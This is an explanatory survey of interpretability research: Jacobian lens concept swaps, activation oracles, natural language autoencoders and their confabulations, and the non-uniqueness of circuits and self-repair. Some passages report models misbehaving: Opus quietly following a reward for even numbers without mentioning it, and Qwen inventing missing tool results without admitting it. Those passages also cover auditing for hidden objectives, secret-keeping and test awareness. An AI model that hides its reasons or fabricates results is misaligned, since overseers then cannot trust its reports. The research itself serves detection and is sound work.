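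J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding matrix maps the first to "Italy" and the second to "France". Layer 20 stores Italy in the second number, and later layers swap the two. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens would decode layer 20's vector, (0, 2), as "France". The Jacobian accounts for the swap and turns the vector into (2, 0), which is correctly decoded as "Italy".

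A Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with how it is using that concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts isolates the general tendency. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might output eventually, as well as the next one. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

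### Swapping one concept for another

The lens also gives every token a direction at each layer, which Gurnee and colleagues used to change activations. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of each direction the residual vector contains and exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

The matrix V holds the two directions, its pseudoinverse V⁺ computes the amounts c, and σ swaps the two amounts. A vector with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the vector perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

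| Task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" | "spider" to "ant" | 8 | 6 |
| Finish a couplet about a soldier marching into the night | "fight" to "light" | "coming fight" | "morning light" |
| Give the opposite of "small" in Chinese | English "big" to "long" | 大 ("big") | 长 ("long") |

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the swap changed a step the model never wrote down. In the couplet, the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. On 50 questions with such an unstated step, swapping the step put the matching new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

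These swaps might have worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", so that replacing it changes the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the unstated step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has.

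A single swap can also change the model's answers to many questions. Replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent it gave. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the right new answer, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had been only weakly present in the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. The lens can express only a small part of an activation. For 90 questions, the researchers averaged activations to build a separate representation of each unstated step, then split each representation into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in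 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder.

In one experiment especially relevant to explaining decisions, researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and other languages, and the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in four kinds of task. Swapping Spanish for French in the model's internal activity changed its answer when it had to name the language. The swap also changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when the passage switched languages partway through.

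A concept can appear in the lens without affecting the output being explained. The lens can also miss information the model uses. Sonnet, for example, wrapped its lines at roughly the right width even though no line lengths appeared in the lens. If a developer finds "dangerous" near the top of the list just before a refusal, they can reasonably hypothesize that the concept may have contributed to the refusal, but they need an intervention to support this.

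### An outside review and a failed replication

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to review the work publicly. The reviewer found the swaps of unstated steps convincing. Working with two collaborators, the reviewer also reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a Jacobian averaged over only 25 prompts. But on some of the prompts they examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the step before it, so the evidence from timing may be weaker in that model.

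The reviewer considers the lens better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them, and expects it to miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. The reviewer also thinks it mostly finds the variables a model stores and reveals little about how the model computes them. Attribution graphs are meant to show that computation.

An independent test on GPT-2 compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens by measuring how highly each ranked the token that the model itself would predict. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. In the medium version, it did no better at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. It also did worse at predicting the following few tokens, even though averaging over later positions should have helped with that. Computing the Jacobian from 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

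The test would give a low score to a lens that ranks "spider" above "8" in the middle layers, even though the Jacobian lens is mainly useful for finding such unstated steps. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, whose two tested versions have only 124 and 355 million parameters. The result doesn't undermine the swaps on Claude, but it means developers shouldn't assume the newer lens is better for every model.

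Both lenses can name a concept only if it has its own token. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), a model should represent the concept "black hole" before answering "event horizon", but the Jacobian lens shows only "black". The paper's Concept Lens uses such fragments and the prompt to propose whole phrases. It then runs the model on each phrase in a fixed context and compares the resulting activations with the original activation.

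In tests of 2,400 sentences on each of five models, this method put the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for a method that needs a fixed list of concepts. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate was at least 80% for every model, so most failures happened because the right phrase was not among the candidates.

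### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation in ordinary sentences. It is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. A developer puts the activation into its prompt, followed by a question such as "What language is this text in?" Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes one design, in which the prompt contains a placeholder token. With r for the residual vector at the placeholder after the oracle's second layer, and h for the activation, the oracle continues with

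r′ = r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

The activation therefore enters with the same length as the vector already there.

Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they know. For example, they might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to name the topic from that activation. The oracle then has to generalise to questions that developers care about but for which nobody has a list of correct answers, such as why a model refused a request.

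The wording of the question can also influence the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that their oracles' scores moved by about 10% in either direction when they reworded a question. In one version they asked why the assistant had given its answer, and in another they asked whether the reason was "ethical concern". The second wording suggests a plausible reply even if the oracle finds nothing in the activation. One oracle, asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, invented an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better training might reduce both problems.

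### How a natural language autoencoder works

The same researchers, mostly at Anthropic, also developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which doesn't require a question. An NLA is a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activation in a passage of English instead of a list of active features.

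The activation verbaliser, a complete copy of the model under study, writes the text. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages. The activation reconstructor is a copy of the same model that stops at layer ℓ, where the activation came from. Its only input is the description, and a learned matrix and offset turn its last residual vector into an estimate of the original activation.

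With AV for the verbaliser, AR for the reconstructor and z for the text, training tries to minimise the squared error

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a sample from AV(h)

The researchers scale every activation to length one beforehand. They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing this average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

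If training began with plain copies of the model, the verbaliser would write nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage usually gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

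Reinforcement learning then trains both models further. The verbaliser samples descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from the new descriptions. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the verbaliser's writing style close to that of the supervised stage.

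The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The formula for L doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the FVE rose. To test whether the finished NLAs relied on a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

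### Changing a decision by editing its description

Because the reconstructor turns any text into an activation, researchers can edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the couplet about the carrot, for which attribution graphs had shown that Haiku represented "rabbit" at the line break. When Opus 4.6 completed the same couplet, the NLA's description at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

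The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in that description. They reconstructed an activation from each version of the text and steered the model with the difference:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus, but it did in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

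The edited text was full of the word "mouse", so the steering vector may have just made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. A second experiment reduces this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus nearly always answered with an even number and didn't mention the reward, but the NLA's descriptions did mention that even numbers were rewarded.

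The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions at the last character of the formula. This edit changed only the reward, not which numbers to choose. They averaged the steering vectors from five edited descriptions and added the result at that position only. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector, and its answers were still always numbers.

However, the share of even answers depends on the size of the reward and on small numerical details of how the model runs, and the experiment doesn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API. The result is evidence about one artificial prompt under particular conditions.

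### False claims about the text

NLA descriptions also contain many false claims, which researchers call confabulations. One description of a text about Korean history referred to a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text never mentioned. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model extract each description's claims about the text and check them.

The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning. Claims about general themes, such as the records of the Joseon dynasty, were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims repeated across the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important with another method.

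These error rates cover only claims that readers can check against the text. A description might also include the claim that the model is trying to mislead whoever grades its work. Readers can't confirm this from the transcript, and the error rate for such claims may be higher or lower.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, argue that the problem goes deeper than occasional mistakes. Their argument has four premises:

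1. An explanation of an activation is faithful only if the activation really plays the role that the explanation gives it.
2. An NLA's score measures how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text.
3. To recover the activation, the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it. The text doesn't have to describe what the activation does.
4. A false account of the activation's role can therefore score as well as a true one, if both lead to the same reconstruction.

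They conclude that a high score doesn't show that the text explains the activation correctly.

Šekrst and Geld imagine a two-part description of an activation. The first part is that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, deleting the second does not change the description's score. Replacing the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction of the activation.

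The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because a true statement about an activation's role might also help to identify it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But these claims were all about the text, not the model's reasoning. False claims on a related topic also helped more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rises with closeness to the right activation, and that true claims help only because they tend to be closer.

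Denamganaï proves a more general version of the conclusion. Let σ be any rule that consistently turns each text into a different one and can be reversed. If the verbaliser follows this rule and the reconstructor reverses it, the result is

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means doing one step after another, starting from the right. For example, σ might exchange "rewarded" and "penalised" wherever they appear. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but a person would read the opposite of what the original description meant. The supervised start makes such a reversal unlikely in practice, and the proof doesn't show that trained NLAs behave this way. It does show that no reconstruction score could rule it out.

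Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained an NLA that started from deliberately implausible descriptions. Its FVE was 0.68, close to a standard NLA's 0.70, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA.

Denamganaï also tested how much readers can learn from released NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account of some aspect of the conversation and several false versions with one or two details changed. Another language model then tried to pick the true account. Its score was the share it achieved of the possible improvement over a baseline that used unrelated evidence.

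The reader achieved 92 to 100% of the possible improvement with the full transcript, but only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with just the NLA's description. For Qwen, the descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74%. The difficulty isn't unique to NLAs, since an activation oracle's answers gave 19% and the logit lens gave at most 7%.

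### What successful edits leave open

Interventions are the best reply to this objection because they test what an activation does. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "rewarded" to "penalised" altered Opus's choice. The reconstructor turned the new word into a change that the model responded to appropriately. This would be surprising if the words in NLA descriptions were arbitrary labels.

They doubt that this confirms the NLA's account of what Opus was thinking. The activation might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, and steering could affect all three in the same way. The added vector might also work like a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalized.

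That last possibility means an edit can succeed even if the original description was wrong. Suppose the activation had contained nothing about rewards and the verbaliser had invented the claim. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" would still have produced a vector pointing towards penalties, and adding it might still have led Opus to choose odd numbers. The random-vector control doesn't test for this. A better control would add the same vector to a prompt that doesn't mention a reward.

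The Jacobian lens is less prone to this problem because its swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts already in the activation. If an activation contains neither "spider" nor "ant", both amounts are zero and swapping them changes nothing. This may be why swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present.

A developer who wants to correct a fault may not need to know whether an activation counts as a belief, as long as changing it has the predicted effect. The question matters much more to someone who accuses a model of deliberate deception. Šekrst and Geld point out that independent evidence is hardest to get in cases such as deception and unspoken awareness of being tested, which is one of the main things Anthropic uses NLAs to find.

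They propose that NLA reports list claims about an activation's role separately from claims that identify the activation. Anyone using a report in a safety audit should first test the claims about role by intervention. If editing such a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If the edit does change it, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as predicted. Reports should also give the rate of false claims about the text, to warn readers that the claims nobody can check may also be false.

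A claim can be true of an activation without explaining the output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly excludes whether the claim describes what the model computes afterwards. In the Spanish experiment, "Spanish" was a correct reading of the activations in every task but explained the answers in only some tasks.

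### Whether the verbaliser adds its own knowledge

A verbaliser is a full language model, so its description may include information that the activation doesn't contain. Given an activation that encodes only "Dallas", it could mention Texas and Austin because it learned geography in training, even if the model under study never derived either one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a related objection called text inversion, in which the verbaliser infers roughly what the nearby text was and rewrites it.

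Researchers can test for this by giving the model a secret that the verbaliser hasn't learned. The same paper used 12 models given extra training to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The verbalisers had learned only from the original models, so they can't have known the secrets from their own training, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. They might still have guessed the word from hints encoded in the activation.

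*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes in words how the activations of secret-keeping models differ from those of the original model. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes much of what they share, including information about the text. The descriptions still revealed the secret word for most of the models, so it is less likely that the word was guessed from the text.

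The verbaliser in Anthropic's own auditing trial began as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it is harder to rule out that it drew on knowledge in its weights that the activation didn't contain. That knowledge could help an auditor discover that a model has a hidden objective, but it wouldn't show that the objective influenced a particular answer.

### Tests of NLAs in November 2026

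In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing published tests closer to the questions that developers ask. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, another open model. One test covered knowledge that the model couldn't easily report, such as the period a book dates from or an essay author's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the original text.

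This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information missing from the model's answers to direct questions. It doesn't show whether the inference happened in the model or in the verbaliser. For example, an activation might encode unusual grammar, from which the verbaliser infers that the author's first language is Thai.

Another test used office tasks that Qwen couldn't complete because a tool was broken. In some runs it made up the missing result without admitting it, and NLA descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts where Qwen invented nothing, a judge wrongly flagged about 1% of descriptions. The results varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to compare different kinds of NLA.

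They also built an improved version of the NLAs that received activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions, but still had to reconstruct only layer 24. At the end of training, they used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied these rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

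All the scores improved during the first 100 of 500 training rounds, but some then fell even as reconstruction continued to improve. On maths problems that Qwen had to answer without written steps, for instance, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that details useful for reconstruction had displaced information useful to a human reader, the kind of divergence Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts.

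They also found that a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. That result comes from a different model, so it isn't a baseline for the Claude NLAs, but it shows that information about the nearby text alone can produce a score in this range.

In the test most relevant to explaining a decision, a judge tried to work out from the NLA's description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers reran it without the mark to find out whether the mark was responsible. The judge's performance didn't improve after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the NLA made a clear difference.

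Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results suggest a different explanation, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B: the activations contain evidence about what caused the answer, but the verbaliser omits it. In a similar experiment on those two models, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could detect whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions of the same activations never mentioned the hint.

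## Why several explanations can fit the same decision

Two descriptions of an activation can differ even when both are correct. This can happen with only two neurons, and it is not caused by language or by the size of modern networks.

Suppose the last layer of a network has two neurons with activations of 3 and 1, and each has an output weight of 1. The logit is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, so the neurons contribute 3 and 1. But a researcher can also treat (3, 1) as a point in a plane and describe it along any two perpendicular directions. For example, one direction could be (1, 1)/√2, along which both neurons rise together, and the other could be (1, −1)/√2, along which one rises as the other falls.

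| Part | Activation | Output weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum direction | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Difference direction | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

The credit is now split 4 and 0 instead of 3 and 1. Other pairs of perpendicular directions give every split from 2 and 2 to about 4.24 and −0.24.

Ablation can't show which split is right. Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves (0, 1), and the logit falls by 3, as the split by neurons predicts. Removing the sum direction leaves (1, −1), and the logit falls by 4, as the other split predicts. Both predictions are correct, but they concern different changes to the network. A developer needs another reason to prefer one set of directions, such as evidence that neuron 1 responds to dangerous requests and neuron 2 to an operator's ban.

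### 45,000 explanations of a tiny network

The two ways of splitting the logit are at least compatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that conflict. They call two explanations incompatible if they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

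Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which equals 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible subnetwork.

In one search, researchers first ran each subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these subnetworks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the neuron's activation. They found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of 536 per subnetwork.

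The other search began with algorithms. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers took two candidate algorithms, looked for neurons that might store the intermediate results, and tested each match by patching. If some neurons store "A or B", copying their activations from a run with inputs 0 and 0 into a run with inputs 1 and 0 should change the output from 1 to 0. A match is perfect if the network and the algorithm give the same output after every such swap. The researchers found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in all.

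These totals overstate the variety. The network has only nine units, counting inputs and output, so many of the 85 subnetworks must be nearly the same. Two different algorithms also passed a strict causal test in the same network, which is more worrying.

The number of explanations also grew with the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with locations, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has far more capacity but also far more to do, so these experiments don't show whether it would have more explanations or fewer. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid subnetworks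 in the last few layers alone.

Each of these explanations had to fit all four combinations of inputs. An explanation of one decision has to fit only one input, so the output rules out even fewer candidates.

### Separate circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2, on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They found one set of connections that could do the task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of them. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total, and both picked the right name every time. The sets shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

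For this test, Chen and colleagues set all the other connections to zero. The result shows that each set can do the task alone, but not that the intact model relies on either one. When they removed the first set and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Nearly all of the second set was still in place, so the sets aren't simply copies of the same mechanism. Chen and colleagues don't think their results invalidate the search for circuits, but they argue that researchers should stop presenting a circuit as the only mechanism behind a task.

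Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied single answers, starting from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. In that demonstration, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, where testing all 4,096 subsets was practical.

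One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer it, a model has to get from the film to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the simpler question of who the main character is, then copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the run on the full question. The answer counts as flipped if "Simba" now gets a higher logit than "Scar".

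| Model | Answers that all 12 neurons flipped | Fewest neurons that flipped "Scar" to "Simba" | Flipped answers with two separate sufficient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Changing twelve random neurons never flipped an answer, which suggests the selected neurons mattered. But in 17 of the 28 flipped cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to flip the answer. A developer who found only one group might easily have mistaken it for the whole explanation.

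Separate groups were more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 on which it led by more. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, but there is a simple reason to expect the pattern. If each of 12 neurons can lower the lead by 1, any four of them can overturn a lead of 3, so the 12 can form three separate groups. Overturning a lead of 8 takes nine neurons, so any two groups must overlap.

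### Different replacement models, different graphs

An attribution graph also depends on which replacement model the researchers trained. Ameisen and colleagues report that paths from the prompt to the output average 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer. For example, the chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features appears only in the per-layer graph.

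Error corrections make both replacements match the original model's logits, so comparing their outputs can't reveal which graph is right. If the original model uses the chain, the cross-layer graph leaves out a real step; otherwise, the per-layer graph contains an artefact. Researchers could investigate by suppressing the Denmark features in the original model and measuring whether Copenhagen features in later layers weaken.

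The explanation also depends on the number of features. In larger dictionaries (sets of learned features), broad features tend to break up into narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. This splitting would explain why the twelve "during" prompts shared no single "say during" feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that such features became less general as the transcoder grew.

Splitting a feature can change which parts of an explanation remain after pruning. Suppose a small dictionary has one "say during" feature that adds 6 to the logit, while a larger one has three narrower features that add 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but if the software keeps only features that add at least 2.5, it keeps all 6 with the small dictionary and only 3 with the larger one.

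In a related problem called feature absorption, narrow features take over part of a broad feature's role. For example, a feature for US cities may respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles. A developer who checked it on a prompt about Los Angeles would find it inactive and might wrongly conclude that the answer had nothing to do with US cities. Smaller dictionaries may reduce these problems, but they capture less of the model's computation.

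### Self-repair after an ablation

Researchers can intervene on a model to choose between competing explanations, but its response can be misleading. When they remove one part, later parts often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

GPT-2 Small has three main attention heads that move the right name to the output in the Mary and John task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the right name normally led by 2.57 logits, and that removing all three heads changed this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

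A backup head that does nothing in the intact model can look exactly like an irrelevant one. Gong, Lu and colleagues prove that no score based only on a single head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always tell them apart. Their method measures the effect of ablating each head with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance. A dormant backup also explains only why an ablation had so little effect, and doesn't explain why the model gave its original answer.

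Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured where the repair comes from. For the same kind of task, they split the result of an ablation exactly:

remaining harm = removed contribution − released suppression − backup response − normalisation effect

Some heads normally lower the logit of the right name. After the ablation they lower it less, and the difference is the released suppression. The backup response is the net change in what all the other heads and MLPs contribute. The normalisation effect arises because the model rescales its final vector, so removing one part changes the scaling of the others. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from the backup response.

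Gupta and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different sizes, removing heads from each that together contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters made up for slightly more than the whole loss, so the right name's lead ended about 0.05 logits higher than before. In the model with 12 billion parameters, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. Ablation alone would have made the heads in the small model look useless or slightly harmful, and would have underestimated the contribution of those in the large one by about a quarter.

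This is encouraging for ablation tests on larger models, and a second model family showed the same trend. But the evidence comes from one simple task, and 12 billion parameters is small by current standards.

### Repair that was there all along

The release of suppression suggests that some self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is true of self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these neurons using a number λ. It is 1 in a normal run, −1 when a neuron has the activation it would have for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. The contribution of a later part r roughly followed a straight line:

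E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −2. In a normal run the part contributes −1, so it works against the answer. When λ is 0, it contributes +1. A researcher who ablated the neuron would see this part start to help and might call it a backup, although it followed the same rule in both cases. Of 81 later parts tested, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those had negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues call these parts counterweights.

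The same scale shows why different kinds of ablation give different results. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. The neutral value is 4, and λ here is the activation minus 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a λ of −4, far beyond the false statement's −1. This strongly reverses the signal, though the researcher may think they have removed it.

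The straight line holds only for λ between −1 and 1, and most of the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues attribute no more than 4.5% of the response in their task to normalisation, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, an earlier study, found that normalisation could offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where the head mattered most.

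In a particularly clear case, Yavuz found that two kinds of ablation gave different results. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities. Replacing their activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because these neurons had nearly the same activation every time. They help the model answer this type of question, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris. If a developer wants to know why the model chose Paris over Stockholm, replacing activations with values from another capital question is a better test than setting them to zero.

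Layers can also correct each other when nothing has been removed from the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, layers tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If a developer finds a feature at layer 20, the next layer may therefore partly erase it before it has much effect on the output.

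### Whether non-uniqueness defeats mechanistic explanation

These results support a general argument against mechanistic explanations of decisions:

1. A mechanistic explanation aims to identify the process that produced an output.
2. Incompatible accounts of that process can't all be right.
3. The usual tests accept many incompatible accounts.

If several explanations can pass the same tests, passing them gives little reason to believe any particular one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

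Explanations that look different may agree on everything that matters for a given purpose. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of tokens. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference, so the tests can distinguish separate mechanisms when they exist.

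A developer who wants to stop a mistaken refusal may be satisfied with any account that correctly predicts which changes will stop it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a philosophical position that supports this attitude. Under constructive empiricism, people can use a theory for prediction and control without believing that it describes hidden reality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise argue that the best explanation depends on what its user already understands and wants to do. However, this defence meets only part of the original aim, because premise 1 requires an account of the process itself.

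Another reply targets premise 3 by proposing stricter tests. Researchers usually remove all the parts that are unimportant according to an explanation and check that the output stays the same. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires the output to stay the same whichever of those parts are removed. If three of ten parts are important, the other seven give 128 combinations to test instead of one, and in practice the method samples them at random.

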